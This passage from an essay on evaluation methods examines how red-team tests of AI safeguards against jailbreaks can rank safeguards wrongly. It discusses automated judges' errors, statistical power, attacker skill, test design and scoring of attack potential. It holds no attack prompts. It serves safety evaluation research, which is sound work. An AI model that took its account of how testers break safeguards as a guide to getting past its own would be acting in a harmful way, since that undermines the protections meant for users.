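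Safeguards can also cause the judge's mistakes by changing how a model writes. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe response for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar finding for models protected by Circuit Breakers. A ranking that relied on such a judge would place those models too low.

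Beyer and colleagues also re-examined a published comparison of two older models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 313 harmful requests. An automated judge scored o1 as resisting about 88% of attacks and Sonnet about 79%, a gap that chance would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.004). When people checked the responses, o1 still ranked higher, at 92% to Sonnet's 90%, but chance could easily explain the difference (p ≈ 0.38). The automated judge's figures are approximate because Beyer and colleagues read them off a chart.

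### How often the choice of judge changes the order

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave eight automated judges the same responses from two small Llama models. One of the researchers also labelled the responses to one of the study's two attacks, 520 from each model. Two judges disagreed about which model was weaker. The table shows the attack success rates according to each of them and the researcher.

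| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The published counts show how this happened. The HarmBench classifier caught 17 of the 22 attacks that humans labeled successful against Llama 2, but only 10 of the 26 against Llama 3. Most of those it missed were responses to requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation's errors were mainly false alarms, on about 2% of failed attacks on Llama 2 and 7% on Llama 3. These were mostly refusals to requests about bombs or other weapons. OpenAI Moderation scores the response without the request as input, so it can mistake a refusal that mentions a bomb for a dangerous response.

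The other six judges scored the models within one percentage point of each other, as the annotator did. The HarmBench classifier's gap was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. So the judges' scores gave different orders for two models that were probably about equally strong, which is much less serious than reversing a large difference.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared models that differed more. They ran eight automated attacks on three open models, using 50 harmful requests, and scored the results in three ways. The table shows success rates averaged over the eight attacks.

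| What counts as a success | Llama 2 | Qwen3 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase in the response | 45% | 74% | 87% |
| A trained classifier calls it harmful | 15% | 18% | 28% |
| A language model finds it specific and convincing | 10% | 23% | 47% |

The rates differ greatly between judges, but the order of the models is the same every time. The order is less stable for individual attacks. For one attack, in which a program revises its request after each reply, the classifier recorded success on 60% of requests against Llama 2 and 34% against Qwen3. The language model reversed the order, recording 8% and 20%. Nguyen and colleagues don't discuss this reversal. The language model was not an independent judge, because it had also helped guide the attack. Still, a non-expert who knows only one technique can't average out such errors across several attacks.

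A judge's errors may depend more on the type of attack than on the model being attacked. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, a widely used program that attacks models automatically and scores the results. They compared Garak's judges, most of which look for set words or patterns, with a language model used as a judge. The two disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 categories of attack, and on more than half of responses in six. Changing the judge could raise or lower a reported success rate by up to 33 percentage points.

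Erez and colleagues found that this uncertainty was similar for all three models they tested. That is encouraging for rankings, since errors of the same kind and size would largely cancel. But their measure of uncertainty is based on overall accuracy, which can be the same even when the kinds of mistake differ, as in the 46% and 60% example. The errors are also less likely to cancel if testers choose their own attacks and use different ones against different safeguards.

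Published accuracy figures for judges can be misleading because most responses are easy to judge. Wan and colleagues' eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 labelled responses. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that the annotator counted as successes, so the disputed responses largely determined the result.

This helps explain why two studies of judges seem to contradict each other. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, found that the HarmBench classifier agreed with human labels on 88% of 400 responses, which included refusals. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that the same classifier was right only 45% of the time on one model's responses to plain harmful requests, and 58% of the time on another's. But the second study used only responses that another judge had flagged as harmful, so it left out the obvious refusals.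 Its low figures mean that judges are unreliable on doubtful cases, though they may still be useful on ordinary test results. Non-experts may produce many doubtful cases. Redwood's contractors, for example, mostly submitted borderline injuries.

### Can non-experts recognise an answer that works?

Using people as judges solves only part of the problem, though they can usually tell whether a model complied with a request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used hired labellers who had passed a ten-question quiz. The researchers checked 90 of their assignments and found 95% agreement on whether a response was harmful. But the labellers were judging compliance, so a response could count as harmful even if its instructions would fail. Wan and colleagues' annotator likewise accepted instructions for weapons or hacking that might not work. These labels don't show whether a non-expert can tell a correct answer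 from a plausible wrong one.

Wan and colleagues offer some evidence that an annotator's knowledge matters, though it comes from their experience annotating responses, not from an experiment. They note that someone who can program can judge whether code would work but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country's history because it sounds plausible. A non-expert would probably have the same difficulty with a chemical procedure.

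Counting wrong answers as successful attacks distorts a ranking if some safeguards produce more of them than others. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier research in which many supposed jailbreaks produced invented or useless instructions, and some models gave deceptive answers that only sounded harmful. Suppose testers get answers to 20 of 50 requests against safeguard X and 25 of 50 against Y, but 16 of X's answers would work and only 4 of Y's. A non-expert judge who couldn't tell which answers work would rate X safer, while an expert would rate Y much safer.

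Wrong answers shouldn't count as successful attacks, even if real novices might also believe them, because instructions that don't work wouldn't help novices cause harm. Believing a wrong answer can also end an attack early, because the tester stops looking for a right one.

### Attackers who get the same result everywhere

Even a perfect judge can't rank safeguards if the attackers almost always fail or almost always succeed. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures how much a failed attack tells an evaluator about whether a system is safe. If a team would succeed with probability q₁ against an unsafe system and q₀ against a safe one, each failure provides

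log₂[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)] bits

of evidence that the system is safe. One bit doubles the odds in favour of safety, and a second bit doubles them again. For successes, the corresponding figure is log₂(q₁/q₀) bits of evidence that the system is unsafe.

| Success rate against a safe system | Success rate against an unsafe system | Evidence from one failure | Evidence from one success |
|---|---|---|---|
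| 10% | 90% | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits |
| 85% | 90% | 0.58 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 1% | 2% | 0.01 bits | 1.00 bit |

Kaur chose hypothetical rates for the first two rows to illustrate the idea. Both teams break unsafe systems 90% of the time, but five failures by the second team provide only 2.92 bits of evidence, less than a single failure by the first. The second team usually succeeds against both safe and unsafe systems, so a success provides almost no evidence about which kind it attacked.

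The weak attacker in the third row has the opposite problem. About 217 independent failures by this attacker would provide as much evidence as one failure by the first team. A success would be informative, but the attacker succeeds only once or twice in a hundred attempts.

The same reasoning applies to ranking two safeguards. If novices succeed 5% of the time against one safeguard and 40% against another, while experts succeed 97% and 99% of the time, it will take far fewer attempts to rank the safeguards with novices than with experts.

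Kaur also warns against counting every message as a separate trial. If an expert sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the one before, the whole campaign is one trial.

### Two zeros are a tie

Suppose testers make 50 independent attempts against each of two safeguards and never succeed. The highest success rate consistent with n straight failures, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

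or roughly 3/n. For 50 attempts it is 5.8%. By Kaur's calculation, even 520 attempts without a success leave room for a true rate of 0.57%.

These limits don't show which safeguard is stronger. If attackers would succeed 1% of the time against one safeguard and 0.01% against the other, 50 attempts on each would produce no successes against either about 60% of the time. This is why FAR.AI's random search could not rank Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Two safeguards also tie when every attack on both succeeds. After 50 successes in 50 attempts, the true success rate could be anything above about 94%.

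One successful attack against one safeguard and none against the other is weak evidence that the second is stronger. If two equally strong safeguards face the same number of attempts, a single breach is equally likely to happen to either. The split would have to reach six breaches to none before chance would produce such a lopsided result less than 5% of the time.

### Too few attempts to decide

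Larger differences can also be due to chance. In the invented example of four safeguards, testers reached 9 of 50 goals against B and 15 of 50 against C, so B ranked higher. If the goals are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 9% to 31% against B and 18% to 45% against C. The interval for the gap runs from 5 percentage points in C's favour to 29 points in B's. The test therefore can't show whether B or C is safer, though it easily separates A, against which testers reached 8% of goals, from D, against which they reached 64%.

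If the true rates were 18% and 30%, the developer would need about 200 goals per safeguard to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Smaller differences take far more testing. According to Kaur, distinguishing a rate of 1% from one of 0.5% with the same reliability takes about 4,670 attempts on each system. Weak attackers often succeed this rarely against good safeguards.

The calculation for B and C ignores that testers tried the same 50 goals against both. If they reached all nine of B's goals against C as well, the two safeguards differ on six goals, all in B's favour. Chance would produce a split that one-sided only about 3% of the time. But if they reached just three goals against both, they reached six only against B and twelve only against C, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 24% of the time. Readers of a report that gives only the totals can't tell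 how many goals testers reached against both safeguards.

Attempts by the same person also tend to succeed or fail together, which reduces the evidence they provide. Kaur gives the standard correction, which is to divide the number of attempts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of attempts in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. If 20 contractors make 25 attempts each and ρ is 0.1, their 500 attempts are worth about 147 independent ones. The loss may be smaller if every contractor attacks both safeguards, because a skilled person is likely to raise the success rate against each.

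When more safeguards are ranked, chance alone tends to produce a larger gap between first and last place. If ten equally strong safeguards each fail on 20% of attempts, and each faces 50 independent attempts, that gap would average about 17 percentage points. More attempts would narrow the gap but would not correct a biased judge. With enough attempts, Chouldechova and colleagues' two equal systems would score almost exactly 46% and 60%, and the false ranking would look more certain.

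## How should a test with non-expert attackers be designed?

More attempts reduce chance error, but they can't fix a test in which the safeguards faced different opponents or the testers were unlike the real attackers. The organiser has to deal with those problems in the design, and can do so in six steps:

1. State which attackers the safeguards have to stop.
2. Measure each tester's skill before the test.
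3. Have every tester attack every safeguard, in random order and for the same time.
4. Fit a model in which the gap between safeguards can change with skill.
5. Have experts re-test the pairs whose order matters to the decision.
6. Report ties and intervals along with the ranks.

### Choosing the testers and measuring their skill

Designing the test starts with identifying the attackers of concern, because the testers, the time limit and the list of goals all depend on who they are. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* also begins by asking developers to state what their safeguards must prevent, preferably naming the attackers they have in mind. NIST's draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), suggests listing "threat profiles", each with an attacker, the tasks that attacker must complete and the harm that could follow. A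 criminal group and a government may use the same AI capability differently, and NIST treats them as separate profiles. An organiser who worries about both may need a separate ranking of safeguards for each.

NIST recommends comparing the red team's expertise, resources and time with the attackers', but gives no scale for doing so. Its appendix on chemical and biological risks gives more specific advice for uplift studies, which measure how much an AI system helps people with a task. This advice would also suit red-teaming. NIST advises researchers to match participants' expertise to the threat profile, test their skill at the start instead of asking them about it, add a control group of experts, and look closely at unusually successful participants.

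A pretest should use older safeguards of varied difficulty. If it included one of the safeguards under test, testers would get extra practice against that one. The organiser would learn little from a single easy task, like the first one in the HackerOne event.

An inaccurate pretest makes the effect of skill look smaller than it is. If half the variation in pretest scores is error, the gap between safeguards will appear to change with skill about half as fast as it does, and the organiser will need roughly twice as many testers to detect the change.

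### Giving every safeguard the same opponents

Having every tester attack every safeguard prevents skilled testers from concentrating on certain targets, as they may in open competitions. It also removes much of the effect of differences in skill from the comparison, since a strong tester raises the success rate against all the safeguards. Randomising the order in which each tester attacks them stops practice from favouring one safeguard.

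Testers shouldn't attempt the same goal twice, because someone who has already got an answer past one safeguard knows what to look for from the next. The organiser can rotate sets of goals instead. With safeguards X, Y and Z and goal sets a, b and c, three testers could follow this schedule:

| Tester | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, set a | Y, set b | Z, set c |
| 2 | Y, set c | Z, set a | X, set b |
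| 3 | Z, set b | X, set c | Y, set a |

Each safeguard appears once in every session and once with every set of goals. But Y never comes directly after Z, so three more testers should follow the same schedules in reverse. The organiser then assigns testers to the six schedules at random.

Rotation doesn't stop testers from reusing what they have learned. Attacks that beat the strongest model in Gray Swan's later competition often beat weaker ones too, so testers who face the strongest safeguard early may bring good attacks to the others, which would exaggerate the gap between them. The organiser can check for this by looking at only the first sessions, though these contain just a third of the data.

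Giving attackers equal time against each safeguard is fairer than giving them an equal number of attempts, because a safeguard should get credit for slowing each attempt. NIST advises uplift researchers to allow as much time as real attackers would have, or to shrink the task if that isn't possible. It also advises them to stop groups from sharing information.

### Letting the gap depend on skill

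The organiser can then fit success curves to the results. For two safeguards, a suitable model is

logit(P) = c + βs + δy + γsy + u + v.

P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, s is the tester's pretest score, and y is 0 for safeguard X and 1 for safeguard Y. The constant c sets the overall level, β is the effect of skill against X, u allows for other differences between testers, and v allows for differences between goals. The gap between the safeguards is δ for a tester who scores 0, and it changes by γ with each point of skill. This γ is the skill-safeguard interaction. If it is 0, the curves are parallel. Otherwise they cross at a score of

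s* = −δ/γ.

If δ is −1 and γ is 0.5, Y is stronger against attackers who score below 2 and X is stronger against those above. But if the 95% interval for γ runs from 0.1 to 0.9, the score at which they switch could be anywhere from 1.1 to 10, even if δ is known exactly. If no tester scored above 1, the results can't show which safeguard is better against experts.

Analyzing results on the logit scale helps to avoid false signs of an interaction between attacker skill and safeguard. A gap in percentage points often grows when attackers improve, even if the ranking stays the same. In FAR.AI's data, the gap between Grok and Gemini was 4.5 percentage points in the random search and 31 in the expert's, which looks like a large interaction even though the ratio of their odds hardly changed.

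### Why interactions are hard to detect

Estimating an interaction takes much more data than finding out which safeguard is better on average. Gelman (2023) derives the difference for studies in fields such as medicine and psychology in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, and the same calculation applies to red-teaming.

Suppose novices and experts each make half of N independent attempts, and each group divides its attempts equally between safeguards X and Y. Each of the four combinations of group and safeguard then has N/4 attempts. Assume the standard deviation of a single result, σ, is about the same in all four.

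The average gap compares N/2 attempts on Y with N/2 on X. Its standard error, which measures the typical size of the chance error, is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

The interaction is the experts' gap minus the novices' gap. It combines four averages, each based on only N/4 attempts, so its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N.

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average gap. Halving a standard error takes four times as many attempts, so an interaction as large as the average gap needs four times the sample. An interaction half as large needs sixteen times the sample.

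*Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* gives figures with the same ratios. If a treatment's main effect is 0.3 standard deviations, a trial needs 664 people to detect an interaction of 0.6, 2,656 to detect one of 0.3, and 10,624 to detect one of 0.15.

A test with an 80% chance of detecting the average gap has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. Gelman adds that the few results that reach statistical significance overstate the interaction's size more than threefold on average.

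But a reversal is a much larger interaction than these. In the table, a gap is attackers' success rate against Y minus their success rate against X, in percentage points. The last two columns give the total attempts needed for an 80% chance of detection, if success rates are near 50%.

| Novices' gap | Experts' gap | Average gap | Interaction | Attempts to detect average gap | Attempts to detect interaction |
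|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 | 5 | 784 | 12,544 |
| 5 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 784 | 3,136 |
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 784 | 784 |
| −5 | 25 | 10 | 30 | 784 | 349 |

Whenever novices and experts rank two safeguards in opposite orders, the interaction is more than twice the average gap, so it takes fewer attempts to detect than the average gap does. But detecting the interaction in the last row doesn't prove that the two groups rank the safeguards in opposite orders. The organiser would also have to show that the novices' gap is below zero, which would take 3,136 attempts by novices alone.

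A developer who worries about experts doesn't need that proof. About 125 attempts by experts would be enough to detect their own 25-point gap.

All these counts assume independent attempts and equal numbers from each group. If experts make only 10% of the attempts, estimating the interaction with the same precision takes 2.8 times as many in total. People also differ in which safeguard suits their methods. Suppose the gap varies from tester to tester with a standard deviation of 20 points. With ten novices and ten experts, the standard error of the interaction can't fall below

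20 × √(1/10 + 1/10) = 8.9 points,

however many attempts each person makes. Such a test could reliably detect only interactions of about 25 points or more. To do better, the organiser would need more people.

### Re-testing with experts and reporting the result

Most tests with non-experts will be too small to rule out that stronger attackers would reverse the ranking of two safeguards, so the organiser should bring in experts for the pairs whose order affects the decision. Twelve safeguards make 66 pairs, but a developer who will deploy only one safeguard needs experts just for those that might be the best. A government that sets a minimum standard needs them for the safeguards close to that standard.

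The experts should normally attack both safeguards in a pair, because a leader attacked by experts will tend to look worse than a rival that faced only novices. They can skip the rival if the leader does better against experts than the rival did against novices, since that already settles the order. The organiser should rank the pair on the experts' results alone. Luck probably helped the leader in the novices' test, and pooling the results would carry that luck into the final ranking.

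Safeguards that the test can't separate should share a rank. In the invented example of four safeguards, B and C would tie for second place. This tie means only that the test was too small to separate them. To show that two safeguards are practically equal, the organiser should decide beforehand which gaps are too small to matter, say anything under 5 points, and check that the whole interval for the gap between them lies within that limit.

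NIST asks developers to record the red team's goal, composition, expertise, resources, access and time. If evaluators published these details with a ranking and reported results separately for each skill level, readers could judge whether the ranking applies to the attackers they worry about.

### When generous conditions change the order

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues is a structured argument that an AI assistant's risk is acceptably low. Its red-teamers are more skilled than the novices of concern and have at least as much access, money and information about the safeguards. Contractors receive a flat wage plus a bonus for raising the risk estimate, while participants in a bounty programme earn money only for requests they get answered. Nobody on the team owns shares in the developer, because owning them would be a reason to fail.

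Each red-teamer's result is a curve showing how many harmful requests they have got answered over time. The ranking of two safeguards can depend on how many answers an attacker needs. Suppose safeguard X takes 40 hours to break, after which every request succeeds, while safeguard Y takes 2 hours to break for each request. An attacker who needs 10 answers would spend 40 hours on X and 20 on Y, so X is stronger. An attacker who needs 30 answers would spend 40 hours on X and 60 on Y, so Y is stronger.

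Giving attackers generous conditions makes a risk estimate more cautious, but it preserves a ranking only if the conditions help about equally against every safeguard, or if the gap between safeguards is too wide for unequal help to close. A bonus that makes every attacker try harder will probably preserve the order. Telling attackers how a safeguard is designed may change it, because that information helps much more against a safeguard that depends on a secret, such as MELON.

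The red-teamers may also start with the easiest requests, though Clymer and colleagues note that real attackers would need answers in a particular order. This freedom makes a safeguard look weaker if it protects some requests much better than others.

Feedback can also change how safeguards rank. The red-teamers can submit an answer every five minutes and learn its score, so they find out when the model has given them a wrong one. A novice without this feedback might act on the wrong answer and lose time. Clymer and colleagues describe a more realistic version in which red-teamers get no advance information about the answer and are penalized heavily for each incorrect submission. A safeguard that leaves attackers with plausible but useless answers would score better in that version.

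Rankings should also count the time attackers lose to bans. Clymer and colleagues have a separate team measure this. Suppose testers break safeguard X in 10 hours with one ban and safeguard Y in 6 hours with five bans, and an attacker would lose 2 hours to each ban. The corrected times are 12 hours for X and 16 for Y, so Y now ranks above X.

NIST suggests compensating for a weak red team by giving it more access to the model or dividing a complex task into pieces. Dividing the task could be unfair to a safeguard whose strength is detecting when a series of harmless-looking requests adds up to something harmful. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) mentions giving evaluators models without safety training, so that they don't miss dangerous capabilities. In a comparison of safeguards, this would remove refusal training from the test and penalise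 the systems that rely on it most.

Clymer and colleagues warn that tests which are too conservative risk "crying wolf". An organiser who doubts that a condition favouring the attackers is realistic can run part of the test without it. If the ranking of safeguards changes, the organiser should use the ranking from the more realistic condition.

### Grading the attack instead of the attacker

*AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, urges AI evaluators to build on what software security testers have learned. They could borrow the "attack potential" scale from Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. jtsec's *The public domain* (2009) lists the scale's five factors as expertise, elapsed time, equipment, knowledge of the product and window of opportunity.

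GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, gives point ranges for two of the factors used to rate an attack, expertise and time. Expertise ranges from 0 points for a layman to 8 for multiple experts, and time ranges from 1 point for less than a week to 19 for more than six months. An attack that takes a layman a few days therefore scores 1 on the two factors combined, and one that takes multiple experts more than six months scores 27.

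In the version for smart cards, evaluators score finding an attack separately from carrying it out. This version is currently in use, and ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025) sets it out for the EU's certification scheme. Separate scores would suit jailbreaks because an expert may need days to find one that a novice could copy in minutes.

An organiser could rank safeguards by the lowest-scoring attack that anyone found against each, which would make the ranking depend less on the testers' skill. If an expert breaks a safeguard with a trick that any layman could have used, the attack should score 0 for expertise. But weak testers may never find the easiest attack, so the test still needs skilled ones. jtsec contrasts certification laboratories, which have limited resources and varying expertise, with real attackers, whom it describes as experts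 with unlimited resources, but many people who attack chatbots are less capable than that.

The European standard EN 17640 is closer to the six steps above. According to iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), it defines evaluators' skill levels and estimates the work each task requires, so that an evaluation fits into a fixed time.

### Tools, programs and small expert teams

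Organisers can give non-experts better tools instead of hiring experts. Redwood's tool made contractors faster against both versions of its filter, and their ranking stayed the same. Ahmad and colleagues describe a method in which people write the first attacks and a program generates many more from them. Tools reduce the number of ties at zero, but people who share a tool tend to find the same weaknesses, so fifty testers may provide little more evidence than five. The organiser can give the tool to a random half of the testers to see whether it changes the ranking.

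Automated attackers can cover many levels of skill cheaply, as Panfilov and colleagues' 22 models did, and can repeat exactly the same attacks on every safeguard. This lets an evaluator see roughly where two safeguards' curves cross instead of guessing from two groups of attackers. But a skilled program may not resemble a skilled person, and in Zhang and colleagues' study, tests with programs and tests with people ranked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini in opposite orders. Programs are most useful for screening safeguards and choosing which pairs people should test.

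A few experts may be better value than many novices. Suppose experts succeed 50% of the time against one safeguard and 30% against another. If the stronger safeguard reduces novices' odds of success by the same proportion, novices who succeed 2% of the time against the weaker one would succeed about 0.9% of the time against the stronger. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 90 expert attempts on each safeguard, or about 1,700 novice attempts. Experts are therefore cheaper if each of their attempts costs less than about 19 times a novice's. Zhang and colleagues paid their experts roughly $140 an hour.

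When only three people make the ranking, however, one expert's favourite technique can decide it. Clymer and colleagues want a diverse team for a similar reason, and suggest a bounty programme to bring in a wider range of methods.

### Matching the attackers to the decision

Approving a deployment requires judging whether its safeguards are strong enough, which even a perfect ranking cannot establish. Comparing companies requires evaluators who are independent as well as skilled, and the UK AI Security Institute recommends that third parties gather or assess the evidence.

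| Decision | Attackers required | Result to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the worst of many candidate safeguards | Non-experts or cheap automated attackers | Wide gaps only, with close results treated as ties |
| Choosing between two filters that both work | Testers who match the attackers of concern, plus experts on both filters if experts are among those attackers or could publish their methods | The gap for each skill group, with its interval |
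| Comparing companies | The same independent testers for every company's full product, from novices to experts, under the same rules on time, access and bans | A separate ranking for each skill level, with ties |
| Approving a deployment | Testers at least as skilled as the attackers of concern, with equal or better access and information, who keep testing after release | A cautious estimate of the remaining risk |
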